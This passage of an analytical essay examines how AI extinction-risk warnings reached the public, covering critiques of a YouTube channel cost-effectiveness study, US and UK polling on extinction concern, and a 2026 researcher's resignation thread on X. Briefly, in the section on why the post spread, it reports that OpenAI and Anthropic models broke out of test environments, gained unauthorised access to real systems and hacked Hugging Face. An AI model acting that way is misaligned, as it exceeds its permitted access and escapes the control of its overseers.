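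The study's second mistake was to credit the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi added up the views of the podcast episodes and got about 1 million. About 12 million of the other views came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which a person could watch without hearing that AI might escape human control. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel and accepted that the figure was very uncertain.

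Trazzi also suspected that advertising had inflated the views of some podcasts. He cited an episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a like-to-view ratio 20 to 40 times lower than he would expect without paid promotion. Abramovitch saw no problem with advertising, since ad spending is part of a channel's cost and some people may discover a video through ads.

Abramovitch's answer holds only when the channel has supplied its real watch time. According to the study's own figures, a promoted view costs about 3 cents and lasts about 15 seconds, so a dollar buys roughly 8 minutes of watch time. But if the podcast is an hour long and he assumes that everyone watches a third of it, each of those views counts as 20 minutes, which gives over 600 minutes per dollar, about 80 times the real figure. Even with accurate watch times, views that a channel has bought are poor evidence of public interest.

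Assuming that people watch 33 percent of every video also favours long videos over short ones. Trazzi found that people watched about 40 percent of a good 12-minute video of his, but 12 percent of the podcasts. Before the study came out, Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, corrected its estimate for his own videos downward. Abramovitch had guessed that people watched half of each one, but Spartz's data showed 30 to 35 percent.

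Liron Shapira, the podcast host who had interviewed Miles, complained that the method is unfair to new channels. His show, *Doom Debates*, came third from the bottom. A new channel has to spend money before it has an audience, so comparing its first year with an established channel's tenth makes it look wasteful. Abramovitch left out future growth because every creator could make an optimistic case for their own channel. Leaving it out is sensible for measuring the past, but a donor choosing what to fund next would want to know which audiences were growing.

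### Minutes, people and emails

Other readers questioned whether minutes were the right thing to count. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. The hour scores higher under the formula, with 240 million viewer-minutes to the introduction's 200 million. Michael Dickens, another reader, argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first.

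Abramovitch thought extra minutes of viewing were worth only slightly less. He was unsure whether he would choose the hour-long video if 4 million people watched it, but he would if 5 or 6 million did. So he valued an hour-long viewing at roughly 20 times a two-minute one, although it is 30 times as long. He doubted that anybody had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less.

The ranking depends largely on the measure used. When Dickens recalculated it using views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and AI in Context came second with 36. When he used the geometric mean of views and minutes, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth.

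TikTok's view counts call for particular caution because they include plays of any length, as YouTube's have since 2026. Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views. According to TikTok's data, 15.5 percent of viewers watched all of it, or about 217,000 people if each watched once, and 11,000 people followed his account afterwards. All three numbers are accurate, but they measure different things. The 1.4 million views might be enough if the aim is to introduce the subject, but viewers have to stay to the end to follow an argument with several steps.

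In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi used Abramovitch's own reasoning to argue that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to protest, write to politicians or change careers. He said researchers should count those actions instead. His best example was the video about a "17-second trick" that the channel Siliconversations made with the campaign group ControlAI in May 2025. The trick was to email a politician through ControlAI's website. The video had led to more than 2,000 emails when it had at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

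ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a channel that explains ideas through cartoons. That video had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video, but Trazzi heard from the people involved that it led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would be only one for every 700 views. Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video persuading people to send the email, while other channels usually talk about AI risk in general and put a link below the video.

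This comparison is the best evidence in the dispute because it connects videos with something people did afterwards. But one person can email several politicians, and viewers who already agreed with Siliconversations may have needed little persuading. The comparison also favours quick actions. Trazzi called his measure a bit short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggested adding scores for originality and for filling gaps left by other channels, but these would again require guesswork.

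In the same discussion, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed multiplying the audience by the share of people who change their minds. Using an average lasting "conversion rate" of 22 percent from the group's surveys, he credited its media work with about 1.8 million conversions. He admitted that the audience figures, mostly newspaper circulation, may be too high. They almost certainly are because, as with the Dutch op-eds, most people who receive a newspaper do not read any given article in it.

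### Why everyone named Rob Miles

Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Rob Miles first, and three people told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. This surprised him because he had estimated Miles's total at 31.6 million viewer-minutes over about ten years, less than half of what the *AI 2027* video received in its first six months.

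Part of the answer is that the estimate was too low. Miles replied that YouTube's data showed 46.4 million minutes for his own channel. Abramovitch had also left out Miles's many appearances on Computerphile, a popular channel about computing. Using the study's own method, Miles estimated another 97.3 million minutes there, about two thirds of a new total of almost 144 million. The Computerphile figure depends on the guess about the share watched, but even if it is double the true number, his total would be about three times the original estimate.

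The people Abramovitch asked were also unusually connected to AI safety. Four were acquaintances who worked in the field. He met the other 46 or so around Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that this skewed the results towards San Francisco and people interested in AI safety. They are a good group to ask about who influenced the field, but their answers are weak evidence about the public.

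Trazzi's simpler explanation was that Miles started earlier. For years he was almost the only person making videos about AI safety with his face on screen, so anyone who became curious about the subject was likely to find him. That would explain why people think of him first, even if newer videos are just as good. It also takes time to start a career in the field. Someone who watched Miles in 2018 has had years to study and find a job, but someone who first heard of the subject from a video in July 2025 had barely had time to apply for a course when Abramovitch was asking his questions.

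Asking people in a field who brought them there can also make a small channel look much more influential than a large one. Suppose that 100,000 people watch a technical channel and 50 of them later work on AI safety, while 5 million watch a popular channel and 20 of them do. People in the field will mention the technical channel more than twice as often. Their answers won't reflect the millions who watched the popular channel, worried a little and stayed in other jobs.

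Abramovitch used the poll to set Miles's audience score at 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. The higher score is partly justified, because Computerphile attracts young people who like technical problems, and some of them are the kind of people a research field needs. But the score is also partly circular, since Miles's viewers count as valuable on the grounds that people near the field watch him. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the study but ranked eighth, mainly because it cost about $4.4 million. That cost would have put it eighth even without the quality scores.

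Miles's videos are therefore weak evidence about how the warning reached a mass audience, though they are good evidence that a video can change somebody's life. The minutes people spent watching them built up over a decade, and without a breakdown by year, nobody can tell how many belong to 2023. He did not release his own account of that year until 2024.

### Ten million views and the next step

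The AI in Context team expected their first long video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by the end of 2025, about 178 times the top of that range. In October they followed it with a video about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had publicly called itself "MechaHitler". The second video had 2.7 million views by late December and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), more than three million by March.

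| By late December 2025 | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |

Dividing the hours by the views gives just over nine minutes per view for each video. Nine minutes is long enough to follow a good part of an argument, but the average doesn't show how many people watched for that long. Nearly everybody may have watched for about nine minutes, or most may have left within two minutes while a minority watched to the end. Anyone who left the *AI 2027* video after nine minutes missed almost three quarters of it.

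YouTube's recommendations seem to have mattered more than celebrity endorsement. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on the site, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, but the team could find no clear effect on its views. A newsletter sent to 500,000 people promoted the *AI 2027* video, but the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time. People who had never heard of 80,000 Hours were apparently more interested than the early viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. This is better evidence of a wide audience than the total number of views, because it suggests that the video reached people who didn't already know the argument.

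The reactions are harder to interpret. Of the people who rated the *AI 2027* video, 97.3 percent liked it, and it had around 35,000 comments. Much of the praise was for the film's look and its presenter, Aric Floyd, who seemed so perfect to some viewers that they guessed he was AI-generated. Others called the video alarmist, or said that chatbots only predict text and could never become superintelligent. These critics had understood that the video was a warning and had watched enough to argue with it, and YouTube counted their views the same as everyone else's.

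The team tracks views and hours watched but has no good data on who is watching or whether they behave differently afterwards. It put links under the videos for people who wanted to act, but later concluded that it could have made the next steps clearer. For its third long video, it built a web page to help people choose between learning more, gaining skills and looking for opportunities.

Visits to the main 80,000 Hours website fell in the second half of 2025, while the videos received 8.9 million views. 80,000 Hours attributed the fall mainly to reduced marketing aimed at newsletter subscribers. That may be right, and the fall could have been worse without the videos. But if one in ten views had led to a visit, the website would have had almost 900,000 extra visits, which should have been noticeable.

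Even the team was very unsure how much a view was worth. Each hour of viewing the *AI 2027* video cost about 11 cents. The team thought that hour might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers had not gone looking for career advice and were probably paying less attention. The equivalent of one hour of reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33.

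## What surveys found people knew and feared

Surveys can show whether people connect AI with human extinction, which YouTube watch time cannot, but the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey in April 2023, 12 percent of American participants named AI among the most likely causes of extinction. In two other surveys that month, 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

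### Why a named danger worries more people

The 12 percent comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that tested news items that spring. It asks people to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question does not mention AI. The 46 percent comes from the pollster YouGov, which asked people how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI ending the human race.

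Marieke, the invented pharmacist, would count as concerned in YouGov's survey but not as aware in the Observatory's. The Observatory's survey allows only three causes per respondent, while YouGov's would let her express concern about a dozen.

YouGov's second April poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, shows how much naming a cause affects the concern people report about human extinction. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine causes, and 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned that humanity will end, so the first figure should have been at least 66 percent. YouGov attributed the gap to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

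People are more selective when they have to choose. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a list and asked them to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. The two polls are more than two years apart, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it:

| Cause | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked among up to three, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
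| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Forty-six percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end humanity, and a quarter were concerned that aliens would. The figure for aliens gives some idea of how much worry people will report just because a pollster asks. The figure for AI is well above that, but it can't mean that nearly half the country had taken in the warnings of that spring.

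The wording is also ambiguous, because people can be concerned about something they think very unlikely. In a forum discussion, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, one reader who considered YouGov a reputable pollster still thought the question's wording probably biased the results. Another pointed to a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, although green parties in Europe had seen no huge surge in support.

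YouGov ran its second poll partly to answer criticism of its first, which covered 20,810 adults earlier that month. In the first poll, the question about extinction came after one that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among other dangers, and skipped the concern question for people who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. The result was still 46 percent. This is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out.

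Support for a six-month pause varied more. With identical wording, it was 69 percent in the first poll and 61 percent in the second. In the second poll, YouGov also randomly gave some people other versions of the question, and support was 57 percent with no arguments and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. Support therefore differed less between wordings than between polls. The first poll took place soon after the letter came out, which may explain the higher support.

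### The Observatory's five surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its open-ended question five times since December 2022. Each time, it used Prolific to recruit about 300 American adults fluent in English. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, an answer of "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as awareness, but "technology" does not.

This rule is reasonable, but "awareness" overstates what it measures. It counts someone who writes "robots" after watching *The Terminator* as aware, but not someone who has read Bostrom's book and found it unconvincing, or who would have listed AI fourth.

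The same margin-of-error formula as for the seven news items, with 300 people in each survey instead of 50, gives these results:

| Survey | Named AI | 95% range | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 29–39% | +10 | ±7.2 |

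The increase from 12 to 15 percent is about nine people. It only just exceeds its margin of error and could easily be chance. The increase from 24 to 34 percent is about 30 people, which is too large to easily be chance.

In a 2023 report, the Observatory described that first increase, from 6.9 to 12.3 percent, as growth of 178 percent. The later figure is 178 percent of the earlier one, so the growth was 78 percent.

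The first survey took place in the month after ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may already have influenced some of the 7 percent. The second came after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article but before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Hinton's resignation, the statement, the Bletchley summit and the crisis at OpenAI all fell between the second survey and the third, when the figure rose by only three points. Awareness may have jumped in June 2023 and fallen back by the following April, or it may hardly have moved. There was no survey in between, so the series can't show which happened.

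Over the whole period from December 2022 to April 2024, the share rose by 8 points, more than the 5-point margin of error. But about 85 percent of participants still listed three other things, even after the subject's busiest year up to then. By August 2026 the share had risen by another 19 points, more than twice the earlier increase.

Existential Risk Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, including the press coverage that came with it. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the survey did not ask people why they had named AI. The group also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years. Awareness rose by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 15 points a year after that. The difference of roughly 10 points a year has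 a margin of error of about 13, so the acceleration is not well established, although the rise itself is.

When the figure was 24 percent, Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, did not think it very meaningful by itself, because some participants had not taken the questions seriously and others had contradicted themselves. He thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to job losses, was still unlikely. He was more confident about the trend, which is sensible because careless answers can distort every survey in a series but create a false trend only if the amount of carelessness changes.

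### Picking from a list in Britain

British data come closer to the peak of the coverage. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots and AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in early June 2023, within about a week of the extinction statement. AI was the only cause whose share had risen since February 2022.

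YouGov (2022) interviewed 1,747 adults for one of that year's surveys. If the 2023 sample was similar in size, the margin of error on the 10-point rise is about 2 points, or a little more after weighting. The rise is the best evidence that the warnings and the new chatbots changed what ordinary people thought of when they considered extinction. It can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the extinction statement, because nobody asked the question between the two.

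It also cannot show that the change lasted, because answers to this list shift with the news. YouGov found that the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43 percent in January 2022 to 61 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine. By June 2023 it had fallen to 55 percent, although the war was still going on.

In the British survey, around one in ten people expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than a year earlier. But 64 percent wanted the government to have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44 percent the year before. About as many, 62 percent, wanted plans for meteorites. Most people apparently now saw AI as a danger the government should prepare for, but did not think extinction was near. When YouGov asked separately what first came to mind about AI, 17 percent of Britons thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52 percent thought of everyday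 effects, such as those on jobs.

A list also reminds people of AI, though less strongly than a question about AI alone. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction without offering any options, and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list in 2023. For climate change the difference was reversed, with 58 percent naming it unprompted and 38 percent picking it from the list. Awareness of AI may have fallen between the two surveys, but that would not explain the result for climate change.

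Rethink Priorities noted that its participants nearly always gave three answers to the open question, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average from a list. A larger share of people should therefore name most causes in the open question, but a smaller share named AI. The researchers offered two possible reasons. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, unless a pollster has listed it as an option. If the second reason is right, the open question partly measures which worries people consider acceptable to mention. Some of the rise in the Observatory's figure may then come from people who already had the worry in 2022 and are no longer embarrassed to write it down.

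The limit of three answers also distorts the results, because people who don't pick climate change have an extra answer to give to something else. Supporters of Reform, a right-wing party, were the British voters most likely to name AI, even though the party had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. They were also much less likely to name climate change. YouGov's American results from August 2025 show the same pattern: 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, while 12 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change. This doesn't mean that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats.

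### Prompted concern since 2023

YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race often enough to form a series for the United States:

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
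| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points after the spring of 2023 and did not recover until 2026. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the low point, along with a higher figure of 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov's March survey had a margin of error of 4 points (YouGov, 2025), and concern had risen 6 points by June (YouGov, 2025). That increase barely exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two such polls.

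Given the fall to 36 percent, the Observatory's small rise over roughly the same period looks less like a general spread of alarm. Both changes could have happened if people who were vaguely uneasy in April 2023 stopped worrying after the headlines faded, while a smaller group who had understood the argument kept naming AI. Neither organisation followed the same people over time, so this is only one possible explanation.

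The series has no figure from before April 2023, so it can't show how much worry the pause letter or ChatGPT added. The wording of the extinction question stayed almost the same between surveys, but the questions around it changed. In the first poll it was the last of three questions. In YouGov (2026) it is number 30 in the published results, after questions on deepfakes, propaganda, lost jobs and dangerous weapons. Those questions could make people more anxious about AI in general, or make extinction seem remote beside fraud and unemployment.

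The national total can also stay stable while political groups diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If three in ten Americans are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 6 points to the national figure. The total in April 2026 was no higher than in 2023, so either much of the liberal increase came after April, or people in the middle had become less worried.

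In 2023, AI extinction risk had no clear political side. By 2026, liberals were considerably more likely than conservatives to worry about it. An early 2026 YouGov poll that didn't mention AI found a similar divide, with 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some of the change may therefore reflect trust in technology companies rather than opinions of the argument for extinction.

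Americans can become more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction without becoming more negative about it in every way. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. The difference is within the margin of error, and the year between the two surveys covers part of the period in which the Observatory's figure rose by 10 points.

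These results cannot be combined with differently worded polls to show a trend. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but the apparent rise from YouGov's 45 percent would be partly due to the change in question.

### Who takes the surveys

The margins of error above account only for random sampling error. They are valid only if the people who answered resemble everyone else, and each organisation tries to ensure this in a different way.

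YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers and weights them so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. In its spring 2026 poll the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count about 100 times as much as another. Weighting reduces bias but makes the estimate less precise, because a few people can influence it heavily. Pollsters call this loss of precision the design effect, commonly estimated as 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation when their mean is 1. YouGov's standard deviation was 0.809, which gives a design effect of 1.65. The simple margin of error for 1,099 people is 2.96 points, and multiplying it by √1.65 gives the 3.8 points that YouGov published.

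The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) uses a probability-based panel, whose members do not simply volunteer. Its summer survey of 1,320 Americans had a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of 3.48 points, much the same as YouGov's. The margins alone do not show which organisation drew its sample from volunteers, because the formula does not account for how people joined.

The margins of error in the table of the Observatory's surveys come from the simple formula, which leaves out the design effect. If those surveys had the same design effect as YouGov's, the margin on the rise from 7 to 12 percent would be about 6 points, which is larger than the rise itself. The later rises to 24 and 34 percent would still exceed their margins, though the last would do so only narrowly.

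Comparison with a YouGov survey gives a more direct reason to suspect that the Observatory's percentages are too high for the country as a whole. In August 2025, 16 percent of YouGov's weighted American sample picked AI from a list. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list, although a list should make it easier to think of. YouGov's respondents picked fewer causes, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest may be because Prolific's users spend a lot of time online and may have taken other paid surveys about AI.

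Participants could also be pasting answers from chatbots, and those answers may well list AI as an extinction risk. If 5 percent of a sample did this and every pasted answer mentioned AI, a true figure of 24 percent would become about 28. Chatbots were much more common in 2026 than in 2022, so pasting, unlike ordinary carelessness, could account for part of any rise between those years. The Observatory could check for this by looking for similarly worded answers or recording whether participants type or paste.

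Agreement with the same extinction statement can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard talk about Soares's book in March 2026. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 93 percent agreed with the statement before the talk. The paper compares this with 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Rethink Priorities' estimate from June 2023 was 59 percent. The dates and answer options also differ, but the 93 percent should not be read as national opinion, because most of those people had chosen to attend a talk on why AI might kill them.

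### Whether the warnings moved the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) found "little strong evidence" that the extinction statement and similar warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk.

Its evidence on regulation includes Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025. Searches are a poor measure of what people want from governments. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75 percent of Americans thought AI should be more regulated, and hardly any of them would have needed to search for the phrase to form that opinion. Their support doesn't show that extinction warnings worked, because people had many other reasons to want regulation.

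The paper's conclusion about concern fits YouGov's American series, where concern was lower in mid-2025 than in April 2023. It fits the British list less well, since the share choosing AI there had more than doubled. The paper also appeared a month before the Observatory's 24 percent figure and most of a year before its 34 percent figure, so its conclusion doesn't cover 2026.

The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what would get them to act. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. One objection is that nuclear war would also kill people on a vast scale, yet it tops nearly every list. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people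 had seen Hiroshima and bombed cities, so they had memories to connect with the danger.

The Harvard survey is a small counterexample. Of 15 people who knew little about the argument beforehand, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe after the talk and none gave a lower one. But all of them had chosen to attend a discussion of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the survey probably missed people who avoid the subject of death, the group the theory is about. The attendees had also listened for an hour, while most people who came across the warning in 2023 saw only a headline.

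Even people who believe the warning may not base their vote on it. In a June 2026 poll by The Argument, an American magazine, about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. The magazine's staff compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much the Supreme Court's decision to end it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

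## The most viewed warning: a resignation post in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In the first, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

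The first post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million on 10 September, less than 48 hours after Coxon posted.

### Similar warnings, very different counts

Lichtenberg compared the post with two earlier ones by people who had left AI companies over safety. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

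| Resignation post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 150 million in 48 hours |

Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's when it passed 100 million, and about 150 times as many as Sharma's after two days. The comparison with Sharma's is fairer because both counts cover roughly the same length of time.

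The gap in reposts is smaller than the gap in views. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours. Coxon's had 164,000 by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. That is about 33 times as many, though Coxon's post had three more days to collect them. People reposted Sharma's warning about once for every 200 views and Coxon's about once for every 1,000. X presumably showed Coxon's post to many people with little interest in the subject, who probably paid it less attention.

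Most of the views came quickly. The post had 169 million views on 13 September, and an article published two days later, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), showed the same total.

### What X counts as a view

According to X's *About view counts*, X counts a view each time someone logged in sees a post, whether in their feed, in a search or on the author's profile. Someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. In its developer documentation, X describes the number as how often a post "appeared on a user's screen" and adds that it is "not unique".

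Neither description includes a minimum viewing time or requires anyone to open the post or read to the end, so scrolling past it apparently counts as a view.

The 150 million views therefore came from fewer than 150 million people. If the average viewer saw the post three times, there were 50 million viewers; if five times, there were 30 million. Only X could find out which is closer. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, nevertheless reported that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The 791,000 likes are a safer lower limit on the number of viewers, since an account can like a post only once. There was about one like for every 214 views.

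X's count also excludes views of posts embedded on other websites, so it leaves out people who saw Coxon's words in a news article. It leaves out people who saw them on television too.

Some accounts also don't belong to real people. In late August, X reported a farm of about 200,000 fake accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). Even if each account had loaded Coxon's post ten times, the farm would have added only 2 million views, or little more than 1 percent of the total, so it would take a far larger farm to explain the post's success.

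The widely quoted view count is for the first post, which does not mention extinction. Axios attached the figure of 115 million views to the sentence about killing everyone, but that sentence is in the third post, and many people who saw the first probably did not open the rest. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, quoted the third post in a reply. His reply had 37.2 million views when Marcus (2026) reproduced it on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. That number is better evidence of how often the extinction claim appeared on people's screens, and it is about a third of the 115 million Axios reported. The third post's own views would add to it, though some people will have seen both.

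The comparison with Leike's post isn't affected by a change in the rules for counting views, as comparisons on YouTube are. X described views the same way in April 2024, a month before Leike resigned. But X may have greatly changed how it chooses which posts to show people since then, which would also affect the view counts.

### Why this post spread

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Forlini thinks this gave the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Coxon could cite the attack as an early warning, an example Hinton didn't have when he left Google in 2023.

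The break-outs probably helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation. In July, after reports of OpenAI's break-out, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter on pacing AI. Lichtenberg found that the political response to the letter did not match the response to Coxon.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is timing. Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need, and he thinks this made them more receptive to bad news about the industry. Several organisations that track opinion found that the turn came in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. X had suggested that Chinese bots were stirring up some of this hostility, but a Clemson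 University researcher checked the accounts and found that most had no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*).

The dates fit Lichtenberg's explanation, but nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post were the ones who opposed data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill also has no particular reason to believe that AI will kill everyone.

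Coxon's colleagues also agreed with him in public. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the first post, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to NDTV, he also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

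Paddo attributes the post's reach to these replies, because safety researchers had been resigning with much the same message for two years while their former colleagues kept quiet. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* likewise treats the replies as more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger replied early enough to affect the post's reach, and his agreement gave journalists a second story. But his reply had far fewer views than Coxon's first post, so a large share of the people who saw that post probably never saw the endorsement. If the replies drove the post's reach, they must have done so largely by generating news coverage and leading X to show the post to more people.

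Preparation also helped. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Coxon also gave interviews the same day. Some critics saw a campaign, and *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. But agreeing on timing with a newspaper is ordinary publicity, and it can explain a fast start better than 169 million views.

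### Cascades

Repeated exposure can also help a post spread, through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger as more likely if they can easily bring it to mind. After seeing Coxon's warning several times, they find the danger easier to imagine and talk about, so other people come across the warning more often too. Each round makes the claim seem more plausible without adding any evidence that it is true.

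Lichtenberg also describes an information cascade, in which people follow others because the others might know something. Suppose Anna and Ben each read the post, decide independently that Coxon is right and repost it. Carla has mild doubts, but she assumes the other two have their reasons and reposts it too. Dev sees three people in agreement and sets aside his own doubts. The hundredth person to repost it sees 99 others who seem to support the claim, although only Anna and Ben relied on their own judgement.

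Small accidents can matter a lot in such a process. If Carla had seen the post first, she might have ignored it, and Dev might never have heard of it. Lichtenberg notes that one post can therefore spread widely after a nearly identical one has failed, for reasons as trivial as the hour it was posted or which accounts shared it first. Chance is hard to rule out here, because we have only three resignation posts to compare and at least five explanations for the difference.

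Zvi Mowshowitz, as paddo reports, used the term "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they already hold once others have done so. This describes Hubinger better than a cascade of beliefs, since he presumably did not come to fear extinction in the 83 minutes before he replied. Coxon had written that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had tried to solve the same problem with a list of signatures. In September 2026, AI researchers may therefore have mostly been revealing fears they already had, while the public, with less knowledge of its own, was more exposed to the effects of repetition.

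### What the post left out

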